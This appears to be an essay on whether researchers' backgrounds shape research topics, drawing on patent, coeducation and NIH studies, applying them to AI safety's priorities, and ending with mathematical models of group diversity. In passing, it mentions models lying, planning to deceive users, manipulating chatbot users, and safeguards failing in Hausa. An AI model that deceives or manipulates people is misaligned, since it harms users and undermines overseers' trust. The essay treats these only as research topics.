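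In his best-known estimate, Koning calculated in The Conversation that there would have been about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, or 12% more, if men and women had invented in equal numbers over the whole period. This estimate needs some care because it assumes that the correlation is causal and that the additional women would have had the same interests as the few who did become inventors.

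Teams with a female lead inventor were 27% more likely than all-male teams to produce a patent with the "Female" label, and teams with women only in supporting roles were 14% more likely. *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020) compared whole research areas. A rise of 10 percentage points in women's share of inventors went with a rise of 1.2 points in the share of patents focused on women, but only where women led teams rather than holding supporting roles.

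Something similar may happen outside medicine. Josh Feng and Xavier Jaravel linked data on innovators to data on their customers and found that innovators tend to create products that people like themselves buy. Their abstract is in the programme for *Gender and Entrepreneurship*, a 2020 American Economic Association conference session.

### When all-male universities admitted women

Unlike the patent data, the history of American universities includes a sudden change in gender diversity. Between 1960 and 1990, 76 research-active universities that had taught only men began to teach women too. Women's share of the average graduating class rose from 7% to 28% within a few years. Truffa and Wong (2025), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, asked whether professors at these universities then published more research related to gender.

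The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same years. Suppose Northern College admits women in 1970 and Southern College stays all-male until 1980. Between the five years before 1970 and the five years after, Northern's professors go from 10 gender-related papers to 18, an 80% increase, while Southern's go from 20 to 25, a 25% increase. Some of Northern's growth would have happened anyway, because interest in gender was rising across the country. If Northern had stayed all-male and grown at Southern's rate, it would have published 12.5 papers. The estimated effect of admitting women is the increase from 12.5 to 18, or 44%.

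The comparison works even if Northern starts from a lower level than Southern, but it fails if Northern's professors were already taking up research on gender faster than Southern's, because the estimate would then include growth that the students didn't cause.

The real analysis covers many more universities and years, and allows for different trends in the humanities, sciences and social sciences. Its main result is the same as in the invented example, a 44% rise three to six years after a university admitted women. According to the 2024 working paper by Truffa and Wong, the average university had been publishing about four gender-related papers a year in the relevant fields and gained 1.8 more. That is one extra paper a year for every 80 or so extra women in the graduating class.

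Truffa and Wong counted a paper as gender-related if its title or abstract contained a word such as "female", "woman" or "mother". In a sample of 540 of these papers, 66% were about gender, 29% analysed differences between the sexes in a study of something else, and 5% did neither. Most of the growth in gender-related papers came from words in abstracts, and the rise in titles alone was too small to distinguish from chance. So the typical new paper was probably a study of something like lung disease that now included female patients and reported their results separately, rather than a study of women's lives.

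Truffa and Wong also checked whether professors had been doing such analyses all along and had only begun to mention them in abstracts. They collected the full texts of 1,134 articles by researchers who had started to use the keywords after their university admitted women. The full texts contained more about gender too, so the change went beyond the abstracts.

Koning and colleagues rejected coeducation as a test, arguing in their 2019 paper that the politics that opened universities to women probably also drew attention to women's health. The objection is reasonable, since most of the universities began admitting women between 1968 and 1972. Truffa and Wong answer that administrators acted mainly for financial reasons. Applications were falling because good male students no longer wanted to study only with men, and Yale's president asked in 1967 "what can women do for Yale".

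Their data mostly support this answer. Universities that were about to admit women had not already begun to publish more on gender than the others. The result was similar after Truffa and Wong allowed for regional trends and for how often each student newspaper mentioned women's rights. The rise was larger at universities that admitted more women. A change in campus mood that student newspapers missed could still explain some of the rise. The result is also clear only for the number of gender-related papers, because the estimates for their share of all papers were too imprecise to show whether it rose.

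### Newcomers' topics and incumbents' topics

A community's research can change because new people bring their own interests or because existing members' interests change. The patent studies can't separate these two causes well. Koning and colleagues estimate that the growing number of female inventors accounted for nearly half of the rise in women-focused patents since the 1970s, which leaves much of the rise attributable to men.

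Truffa and Wong followed individual researchers over time. Those who had published at a university before it admitted women were mostly men, and after it did, they wrote 57% more gender-related papers a year. The average per person was tiny, rising from 0.05 papers a year to 0.08, or from one every 20 years to one every 12 or 13. But universities have many professors, and these changes of interest accounted for at least 46% of the total increase.

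Newcomers also contributed to the increase. The universities hired more female assistant professors, and the share of researchers with an earlier interest in gender more than doubled. But at women's usual rate of output, their larger share of the faculty explained only 6% of the increase.

Truffa and Wong found signs that contact with female students could have changed professors' interests in three ways, one of which was through teaching. In the course catalogues of 22 universities, the number of classes related to gender rose by about five a year after women arrived. At Yale, female students criticised Freud's views on women in the classes of the psychologist Roy Schafer, who published "Problems in Freud's Psychology of Women" four years after the university admitted women. Nobody has data on which professors taught which students, so the catalogues are only suggestive.

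Psychologists often use their own students as research subjects. In one leading journal, 73% of the articles in 1966 relied on college students, mostly men. A psychologist at an all-male university who wanted to compare the sexes had to find women elsewhere. After these universities began admitting women, the growth in gender-related psychology came from experimental papers. Some of these psychologists may have wanted to study women for years and lacked only female volunteers.

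New colleagues may also have had an effect. Male researchers did not co-write papers with women more often than before, but the papers they co-wrote with women were more likely to be about gender. The women may have suggested the subject, or men who had become interested in it may have sought out a colleague who knew about it.

This seems to conflict with the patent research, in which women in supporting roles had little or no effect on whole research areas, since undergraduates have even less power than junior inventors. The most likely explanation is that professors choose their own topics, so a professor who hears a good question from a student can work on it. Junior inventors usually join projects that a company has already approved, and the colleagues who might have listened to them often do too.

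### Race, topics and research money

*Intersectional inequalities in science* (Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues, 2022) compared research topics by race as well as gender. The researchers examined 5.4 million articles from 2008 to 2019 with first authors based in the United States, and sorted those in the social sciences, humanities and health into several hundred topics. Black authors wrote a larger share of the articles on racial discrimination and health disparities than of articles overall. The same was true of Latino authors on immigration, and of women on gender-based violence and pregnancy. White authors were spread most evenly across topics, partly because they wrote most of the articles.

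The data contained names but no information about race, so Kozlowski and colleagues used census figures on surnames. If 70% of the people with a surname were Black and 30% were white, they counted 0.7 of an article by someone with that surname towards the Black total and 0.3 towards the white total. The method can't determine any individual's race. It also mixes the groups together, which probably makes the differences between them look smaller than they are.

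They estimated that if authors over the past 40 years had matched the demographics of the 2010 US population, there would have been 29% more articles on public health, 26% more on gender-based violence and 18% more on mental health. They rightly call this scenario coarse, since it assumes that people who never became scientists would have chosen the same topics as the scientists in their group. Some of those scientists may have entered science because they cared about these topics.

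Scientists need money to study the topics that interest them. Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, analysed 157,549 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for its main research grant. Between 2011 and 2015, the NIH funded 17.7% of applications from white scientists and 10.7% of those from Black scientists. Hoppe and colleagues used software to group the applications into 150 topics by their wording. Eight topics, mostly about health disparities and prevention, contained 37.5% of the applications from Black scientists, and six of the eight had award rates clearly below average.

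NIH reviewers first choose which applications to discuss in full. That stage contributed most to the racial gap, but topic made little difference there. Among the applications reviewers discussed, topic accounted for about 21% of the remaining gap. Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers found some topics less exciting. Grants in the topics with the lowest success rates typically led to more influential papers, judged by citations, than grants in the topics with the highest, so the less successful topics were not obviously worse.

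Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021) changed the explanation with a re-analysis, *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, which took into account that the NIH consists of separate institutes with separate budgets. The National Eye Institute funded 15.5% of its first-time applications, while the institute for minority health funded 6.2%. Reviewers gave similar scores to the topics that Black applicants favoured and to other topics. The favoured topics did worse mainly because they went to institutes that could fund a smaller share of the applications they received. Lauer co-wrote both papers, and he and his three co-authors on the re-analysis worked at the NIH, so it was not an independent assessment of the agency, but its figures are easy to follow and correct a real omission in the earlier paper.

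Reviewers can be biased against applicants even if, as the re-analysis found, they are not biased against topics. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women of colour in universities, describes another study in which reviewers gave Black applicants lower scores than white applicants matched on gender, career stage and other characteristics.

### New ideas that others don't use

Funded research can also fail to influence anyone. Hofstra and colleagues (2020) examined the doctoral theses of nearly everyone who earned an American doctorate between 1977 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. They treated a thesis as novel if it linked concepts that no earlier thesis had linked, and counted how often later theses used the new link. According to *Harassment as a consequence and cause of inequality in academia*, the study found that scholars from under-represented groups produced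 more novelty, but their contributions were discounted by others and did less for their careers. Hofstra and colleagues called this the diversity–innovation paradox.

Scientists may ignore good ideas because of who proposes them, or unusual combinations of concepts may often be less useful or harder for others to build on. Counting links between concepts can't show which explanation is right. Kozlowski and colleagues found that women received fewer citations than men even within the same health topics, which fits the first explanation, but they didn't account for the prestige of each author's university.

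Diversity and originality don't always go together. *Disentangling the collaboration premium*, a study of how team diversity relates to citations, cites research in which international teams received many citations but did less novel work than other teams. Explaining an unusual idea across languages and time zones takes effort, so a team may settle for a safer one. Hofstra and colleagues, by contrast, studied doctoral students, who mostly write alone and don't have to persuade a team.

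### What carries over to AI safety

Nearly all of this evidence concerns topics related to the researchers' own group. Women studied women's health, and Black scientists studied health disparities that affect Black patients. Koning and colleagues limited their argument accordingly: "Not all inventions are, or can be, gendered." Truffa and Wong excluded mathematics, physics, engineering and computer science from their main analysis because researchers in those fields rarely publish anything related to gender.

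Some AI safety problems, like problems in women's health, mainly affect one group. Sexual deepfakes mostly target women, and a chatbot whose safeguards fail in Hausa mainly endangers Hausa speakers. A researcher from the affected group is more likely to have experienced the problem or to know someone who has. For problems like these, the medical evidence gives good reason to expect researchers from different backgrounds to choose different work.

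The evidence gives much less reason to expect scientists' backgrounds to affect whether they study problems that everyone shares. For example, women and men, or Nigerians and Norwegians, have the same stake in whether researchers can detect from a model's internal computations that it is lying. How urgent they find that question probably depends more on what they have read and what they expect from AI than on their gender or nationality. None of these studies tested whether differences in reading and expectations change which topics a field studies.

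The two kinds of problem overlap, though. Atrial flutter is also a shared problem, but female inventors found aspects of it that affected women differently. A researcher who grew up speaking Yoruba might ask whether the lie detector works when the model answers in Yoruba. That would change what people test within an existing topic rather than give the field a new one.

Contact with newcomers may influence research topics less in AI safety than it did on campuses. Women came to make up more than a quarter of the graduates at the average university in Truffa and Wong's study, and professors taught them every week. A laboratory that hires one engineer from Nairobi gets far less contact, and many safety researchers work at companies or non-profits where they teach no undergraduates. The nearest equivalent is probably supervising fellows, since mentors talk regularly with somebody new.

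The psychology result may transfer better, because AI researchers also depend on human participants, for example to judge a model's answers. A team that can recruit only English speakers in rich countries will find it hard to study whether people elsewhere get worse advice. Cheap access to a wider range of participants might change the questions such teams ask, even if their staff stayed the same.

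Newcomers' freedom to choose what they study is likely to matter a great deal. Mentors in the MATS fellowship decide what the fellows work on, so diversifying the fellows could be like adding women to patent teams in supporting roles. Diversifying the mentors would be closer to having women lead the teams. As in the NIH case, budgets can also hold a topic back even when reviewers think well of it. If none of AI safety's few large donors funds a subject, it will get little attention however many researchers want to study it.

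Selection could weaken the effect further. Koning and colleagues note that in organisations that have long favoured men, the women who advance are often those who share the prevailing attitudes. MATS's score for agreement about AI risks could work similarly, because women who score highly have, by that measure, much the same priorities as men who do. Admitting more of these women would make the field fairer to female applicants but might barely change which problems get studied.

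When researchers take up new topics, they usually give less attention to others. Truffa and Wong found no rise in the number of papers per researcher after women arrived, so the new work on gender probably displaced other work. At a university that published about 128 papers a year in the relevant fields, a shift of fewer than two papers a year would be hard to notice. In AI safety, only a handful of people may be working on a given problem, and losing two of them to other topics could stop work on it. Whether that change would be worthwhile depends on what they had been working on and what they took up instead.

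## Which problems AI safety research favours and why

Whether newcomers would improve AI safety's choice of problems depends on what its researchers already study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 3,550 papers by the risks they address and the remedies they propose. About half were papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the safety papers from an earlier review and the work of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers.

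The safety papers dealt most often with badly specified systems, such as a model that does well on its training data but poorly elsewhere, or a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Many also dealt with opaque models or systems that fail when conditions change. The most common remedies made models more robust to unusual or hostile inputs. Much of the field's output is therefore close to ordinary engineering, whether or not its researchers worry about human extinction.

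Participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to design or judge it, were common in the ethics papers but almost absent from the safety papers. The safety papers also had few methods for understanding bias and covered AI's effects on workers and the environment much less than the ethics papers did. Ethics researchers, in turn, did not study how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. One person labelled all the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the finer distinctions depend on that person's judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out safety papers about particular applications, such as electrical grids, which makes the field look more abstract than it is.

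Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for research on AI systems already in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After dividing credit for joint papers, they counted 8 company papers on misinformation, out of about 1,500. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords like "hospital" and "clinician", so they probably missed some relevant work, but they would have had to miss many papers for the true percentages to be much higher.

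The companies had also largely left research on bias to universities. The companies' choices have a large influence on other researchers relative to the number of papers they publish, because their papers averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22.

### How far apart safety and ethics research are

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant.

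Each paper's score was the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety keywords scored 1 and counted as pure safety, while one with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75 and counted as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers.

Roytburg and Miller then scored authors in the same way and linked any two who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. Homophily, the share of links between authors in the same field, was 83.1%. If authors had chosen their co-authors at random, it would have been about 50%, because the two fields are similar in size.

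The gap is real, but the method exaggerates it. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both authors' scores, which makes their labels more alike. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have changed at least one of their labels. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling also breaks the connection between a paper and its authors' labels, so it can't correct for this.

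51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had mixed scores. The published percentages are consistent with each other if Roytburg and Miller assigned each of these authors to the nearer field. Someone whose keywords were 55% safety would then count the same as someone who had never mentioned fairness.

Classifying papers by keyword can also hide work that belongs to both fields. Ethics researchers often write about "transparency" where safety researchers write about "interpretability". A paper on whether a chatbot's safeguards fail more often in Hausa might use only the keyword "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round safeguards) and so count as pure safety, even though it is about unequal treatment.

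Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which are papers released without peer review, partly to avoid counting the same work twice. Ethics researchers have two conferences of their own in the sample, while many safety researchers publish their latest work as preprints or forum posts. The safety half of the sample therefore leans towards academics who write for general machine-learning conferences. The 83.1% figure understates the gap between the fields if those academics are more likely than forum regulars to have colleagues in ethics, and overstates it if the missing preprints include many joint reports on policy.

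Roytburg and Miller also state in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors rather than papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When the safety and ethics labels were randomly shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people hold most co-author networks together, so the result is little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

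Their measure of distance is more informative. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. That is a moderate separation, and it may be shrinking. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields' abstracts had become more similar, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics, although AI writing tools may have made abstracts in general more alike.

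### Research with human participants

The two fields also differ in how they gather evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The respondents were 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (in fields such as psychology and human–computer interaction), 25 governance researchers and 10 philosophers or other theorists.

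Every respondent considered four risks: programmers losing their skills, languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. For each risk, they rated several research methods on a five-point scale. The methods included some with human participants, such as testing whether a more transparent system helps judges decide fairly, and some without, such as running a model on an automated benchmark.

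For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated human studies 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives. Technical researchers also preferred human studies, but by about 0.4 points, and the 0.32-point difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.017). For a milder future risk, the same estimates imply almost no preference among sociotechnical researchers and a slight preference for benchmarks and similar methods among technical researchers.

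Researchers from different disciplines did not differ detectably in how serious they thought the risks were (p = 0.172), so the technical researchers' lower opinion of human studies probably doesn't come from caring about different risks. With only 93 people, though, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

Practical obstacles mattered more than opinions about method. Respondents rated barriers to research with human subjects on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while a preference for leaving such work to others scored 1.3. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. Some junior researchers had supervisors who opposed work with human subjects. One woman in a theoretical group avoided it because she feared that colleagues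 would dismiss it as "'woman' research".

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a single conference on safe and ethical AI, and 91% of the respondents worked in North America or Europe. Only seven worked in industry. Everyone on the research team studies human participants, and they suspect that the strongest sceptics were less likely to take part. If so, the gap between technical and sociotechnical researchers is wider than they measured.

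### Languages and countries

Safety researchers mostly test AI systems in English. In 2025, Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 publications on language model safety. According to a summary in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), they found that even widely spoken languages other than English received very little attention, and that the gap was growing. Many papers also poorly documented which languages they covered.

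*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a narrower set of studies, excluding those that considered only English. English was still the most common language in studies of benchmarks, training methods and attacks, partly because researchers who test another language usually include English for comparison. The review also covers only papers written in English, so it would miss a safety study published in Chinese or Portuguese. Even so, neglecting other languages has practical consequences, because safeguards failed far more often in languages with little training data.

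The languages with the least data are the hardest to add to safety benchmarks. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) assesses which African languages future safety benchmarks should cover first. Its criteria include how well existing datasets cover a language, how well current models handle it, and whether countries have AI strategies. Starting with the languages that have the most data makes sense if the aim is to produce a working benchmark soon, but speakers of a language with no datasets may face the greatest risk and would wait longest.

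A fairness test designed for one country may not suit another, even after translation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes work by Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) and others on fairness research designed outside India. Western researchers tend to focus on race and gender. India has 22 official languages, more religious conflict and a history of caste, so a test built around American categories would miss some of the most important divisions there. A hiring system could treat men and women equally in Hindi and still mark down applicants whose surnames suggest a low caste. An engineer who grew up with caste is more likely to think of checking surnames, but anyone can run the test once it is published.

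### Research interests of women and men

Among 719 applicants to MATS's summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes who gave their gender, interest in interpretability skewed most towards men and interest in governance skewed most towards women. Women were also more interested in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together. MATS explained the differences by noting that software engineering and physics are about 80% male, while the humanities are about 60% female. If that is right, the differences come from applicants' training, and recruiting more female physicists would do little to change which topics applicants prefer.

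The AE Studio survey found similar differences of opinion. Women who responded were slightly less likely than men to think of alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, and were more likely to want the field to draw on other disciplines. But only about a dozen of the alignment researchers who responded were women, so a few different answers could have reversed these results.

A commenter on *Announcing Athena Women in AI Alignment Research*, a post about a programme for women, objected that female scientists' better understanding of women matters less in alignment, because AI systems are neither male nor female. Gender could still affect which topics researchers choose, since male and female MATS applicants differed in their interest in interpretability and governance, though neither field is about gender.

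The available topics can also affect who applies. Mancuso et al. (2023) found that women were less likely than men to apply for research funding, and that the topics of the funding calls, which were further from women's research interests, explained the whole difference. They found that masculine wording in the calls did not help explain it. If AI safety programmes advertise mostly interpretability, most applicants will be interested in interpretability, and organisers may then conclude that nobody wants to work on anything else.

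### Other explanations for the pattern

If similar people choose similar problems, the field will have gaps like these. But other causes could produce the same gaps even in a very diverse field.

Many safety researchers deliberately prioritise problems that could do enormous harm and that few other people are studying. When the field was tiny, they could reasonably leave bias to the larger community already studying it. That argument is weaker now, because Roytburg and Miller's sample contains about as many safety papers as ethics papers, though many of those safety papers concern robustness rather than catastrophe. A preference for neglected problems also can't explain the focus on English, because hardly anyone works on safeguards in Hausa. People who have read the same books may judge severity in the same way, so researchers' homogeneity may partly explain these priorities.

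Funders are another possible cause. Bo and colleagues point to grant programmes from OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute that were mainly for technical work on alignment, which may have discouraged people from proposing human studies. In AE Studio's parallel survey of effective altruists, respondents rated AI risk at 3.84 out of 5 as a promising cause but expected other members of the movement to rate it at 4.43. They preferred global health and animal welfare. AE Studio noted that the movement's spending matched members' expectations of others' views more closely than their own views. Perhaps members had inferred the community's priorities from its largest donors.

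Money doesn't fully explain which problems researchers choose. Published grants specifically for interpretability total only about $1 million, yet the number of preprints on the subject rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. General grants and company salaries paid for much of that work, but no donor had to single out the topic for it to become popular.

Training programmes also influence which topics researchers work on. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 44% of fellows worked on interpretability. MATS then decided to reduce that share and to support mentors in governance. A commenter on its retrospective argued that the cohort's research interests were "a function of the program and its selection process". MATS's plan supports this view, because there would be little point in changing the mix of mentors if fellows' interests were fixed.

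Researchers also need access to the systems they want to study. AI companies hold the records of how people use their products, while outside researchers must rely on incident reports and a few released chat logs. This helps explain why university researchers publish little about harms in use. But companies devote an even smaller share of their papers to high-risk subjects than universities do. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives, since a detailed study of how a chatbot manipulates its users could become evidence in a lawsuit. Companies may do such research privately, and they revise their models in response to user feedback. Bo and colleagues note that some have very recently begun to publish research on how people use their systems.

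Ease of measurement probably matters a great deal. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell compare two kinds of bias in language models. Developers can easily spot an openly hateful statement and train a model not to make it. Subtle differences in how a model describes people from different groups are much harder to detect, and they persist in trained models. A researcher who needs a clear result before the next conference deadline will probably choose the first problem. AE Studio suggested that interpretability and testing were popular among the alignment researchers it surveyed because these areas offer visible, measurable and prestigious progress. AE Studio has a stake in that explanation because it wants more work on neglected approaches, but the cost figures from Bo and colleagues support it.

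Governments have changed what they mean by safety. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American equivalent became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Researchers who depend on government grants or contracts may now have more reason to study cyberattacks than discrimination. These changes could prolong the gaps that Strauss and colleagues found, but they can't have caused them, because most of the papers examined came out before either change.

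### Extinction risk and present harms

Some critics go beyond the charge of neglect and argue that concern about extinction diverts money, talent and public attention from people whom AI is already harming, many of whom are marginalised in other ways. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. These critics object that fairness is always put off until a speculative danger has been dealt with.

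In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that the two concerns are harder to separate than this suggests, because present harms can grow into catastrophes. The main example is social media, where recommendation algorithms that narrowed what people saw also helped to spread polarisation and misinformation, which contributed to mass violence in some countries. If so, someone who cares only about catastrophe still has a reason to study today's systems.

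Defenders of research on extinction risk can reply that extinction would kill everybody, including the people the critics want to protect. A farmer in Malawi has as much to lose as an engineer in San Francisco, and less influence over whether it happens. This is a good answer to the charge that extinction is a concern only for the privileged. It doesn't settle how much effort the risk deserves, because that depends on how likely extinction is and whether research can make it less likely, and many critics dispute both.

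Precautions can also hurt some people more than others, even when everyone shares the danger. If a safety rule delays a medical chatbot by two years, a patient with a good doctor loses little, while someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic may lose a lot.

Another reply is that the two agendas share methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in their review that both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how to learn human values from people's judgements, and what happens when a system meets data unlike its training data. A technique for finding concepts inside a model might reveal that the model is planning to deceive its users, or that it associates certain surnames with poor job performance, but researchers would have to look for the surname association. At the time of the review, ethics researchers had not widely adopted some of the newer interpretability methods, so a method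 that could help both fields doesn't automatically benefit both.

Some engineers also object on practical grounds that ethics research's demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for a developer to know what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The complaint is fair for some papers, but a test of whether safeguards work equally well in Hausa and English is as specific as safety research.

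The distraction argument also assumes that attention to one problem takes attention away from the other. At the conferences Roytburg and Miller studied, the combined output of safety and ethics research grew from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, and the two fields published almost equal numbers over the whole period. There is no sign that safety research reduced the number of ethics papers, although ethics might have grown faster without the competition.

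The argument is more plausible inside companies, where Strauss and colleagues found that work on bias declined while work on alignment and testing grew. They blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on extinction. Their count of papers can't separate the two causes, because a manager could have moved staff from bias to alignment either out of fear of extinction or to make a more useful product.

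### How to tell the causes apart

To find out how much homogeneity matters, researchers would need to change who does the work while keeping money, access and tools the same. A fellowship could give people from different backgrounds the same budget and models and let them choose their own topics. If they still chose much the same problems, the field's incentives would be the more likely cause. If they chose different ones, background would matter, as long as the fellowship had not selected people who agreed with its priorities.

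Recording each fellow's reading, training and estimates of risk before they choose a topic would help explain their choice. If women and men chose different topics, but the difference disappeared among people with the same degree, training would be a likelier cause than gender. The programme might then gain more variety by recruiting from other disciplines than by balancing the numbers of men and women within computer science.

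The reverse test keeps the people the same and changes their circumstances. A donor could offer large grants for research on harms that arise when AI is used, then follow the researchers already in the field, as Truffa and Wong followed professors when universities began to admit women. If many of those researchers switched topics within a year, lack of money had probably been holding them back. Counting applications would not be enough, because Mancuso et al. found that the topic of a call also affects who applies.

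Companies could test whether limited access to data affects what academics study by giving outside researchers secure use of company records, which Strauss and colleagues recommend for other reasons. If university research on persuasion or medical advice then increased sharply, that would show that academics had already been interested in these topics.

A funder could run an experiment on languages. It could list twenty African languages that are about equally ready for a safety benchmark, pay for benchmarks in ten chosen at random, and count the safety papers on all twenty a few years later. If papers appeared only for the ten with benchmarks, and many were written by people who spoke none of those languages, the main obstacle would have been a lack of benchmarks. If native speakers wrote nearly all of those papers, the field would need both benchmarks and speakers.

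## When a mixed group makes fewer errors

Researchers with different backgrounds who work on the same problem might reach better answers than a more uniform group, because they make different mistakes. Economists, mathematicians and philosophers have built models of when this happens. In some models, people average their estimates. In others, they take turns improving a solution, or run experiments and share the results.

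### Averaging estimates

Suppose three researchers each estimate how often a chatbot's safeguards fail, and they use the average as their joint answer. The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised, gives the exact error of that average:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared difference between the individual estimates and the group's average. In the proof, each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring these sums and averaging them over the group leaves only the variance and the squared error of the group's average, because the differences from the group's average add up to zero.

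In the table, the true failure rate is 20%.

| Estimates (%) | Average | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 66.7 | 2.7 | 64 |
| 10, 12, 32 | 18 | 102.7 | 98.7 | 4 |
| 10, 12, 2 | 8 | 162.7 | 18.7 | 144 |

Replacing the estimate of 14 with 32 makes the individual estimates less accurate on average, because 32 is further from the truth. But 32 is too high and the other two estimates are too low, so most of the error cancels. Replacing 14 with 2 also adds variety, but it more than doubles the group's error because 2 is too low, like the other two.

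The variance can't be negative, so the group's squared error is never larger than the average individual's, but it can be larger than the best individual's. In the first group, the researcher who guessed 14 has a squared error of 36, while the group's is 64, so someone who knew in advance which researcher was best would have done better to ask only that one.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects to how Page has sometimes used the equation, as when he said in a lecture that crowds go badly wrong when they consist of like-minded people who are all mistaken. A varied crowd can go badly wrong too, if its members are far enough from the truth. In Romaniega's example, the variance more than triples and the group's squared error becomes over forty times larger. Page makes much the same point in *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warns against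 simply choosing the most varied group, because its members would have to be less accurate.

The theorem holds for any set of numbers, so a team can't use it to predict whether its next recruit will be the person who says 32 or the person who says 2. That depends on how people's errors are related.

### When errors are correlated

Suppose *n* researchers make estimates that are right on average, each with variance *s*², and the correlation between any two researchers' errors is *r*. The variance of their average is then

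*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the estimates. Each estimate contributes its variance *s*², and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs contributes *rs*². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average.

If each researcher's error has a variance *s*² of 1, the error in the average of ten researchers' estimates has a variance of 0.55 when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 0.19 when it is 0.1. Expanding the first group to a hundred researchers would only reduce its variance to 0.505. No number of additional researchers could bring it below 0.5, which two researchers with uncorrelated errors would achieve.

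Now suppose that an equally accurate outsider, whose errors are unrelated to the others', replaces one of the ten researchers. The variance falls from 0.55 to 0.46, lower than any number of insiders could reach. Even a much less accurate outsider, with nine times the variance of each insider, would lower the group's variance slightly, to 0.54.

This is the best mathematical argument for recruiting outside a close-knit community, but its assumptions are hard to meet. It assumes that errors are wholly unrelated, which is probably rare, since even programmers who work separately make some of the same mistakes. It also assumes that the estimates are right on average. If ten teams test a chatbot only in English and it fails more often in Hausa, all ten will underestimate the overall failure rate, and averaging their estimates can't remove the shared error. To help reduce that error, an outsider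 from another country would have to test the chatbot in Hausa rather than repeat the English test.

Researchers also have to form their estimates before they hear one another's. If the outsider says 32%, learns that two respected colleagues said 10% and 12%, and revises the estimate to 13%, the group loses most of what the outsider could have added.

### Taking turns at a problem

Much research is a search for something that works, and the average of two designs may not work. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about this kind of search, and they and others have summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability". Under the theorem's conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the individually best ones.

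Romaniega illustrates the conditions with a small abstract example. To make it concrete, suppose a safeguard has four versions, and three engineers know how to improve some of them.

| Starting version | Attacks blocked | Ana's result | Ben's result | Cara's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | Version 2 | No change | Version 2 |
| 2 | 50% | No change | Version 3 | No change |
| 3 | 75% | Version 4 | No change | No change |
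| 4 | 100% | No change | No change | No change |

If every starting version is equally likely, Ana is the best engineer. The versions Ana ends with block 75% of attacks on average, while Ben's and Cara's each block about 69%. But if Ana starts from version 1, Ana gets stuck at version 2, and so would ten copies of Ana. Ana and Ben together always reach version 4. From version 1, Ana gets to version 2, Ben turns that into version 3, and Ana turns that into version 4.

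Ana and Cara are also a mixed pair, but they average only 75%, because Cara can't do anything that Ana can't. Ben and Cara average 81%, which is better than Ana alone. (By the theorem's own measure, Romaniega is therefore mistaken in writing that no group without the best solver could outperform that solver in this example.) The benefit of mixing depends on whether one person can make progress where another is stuck.

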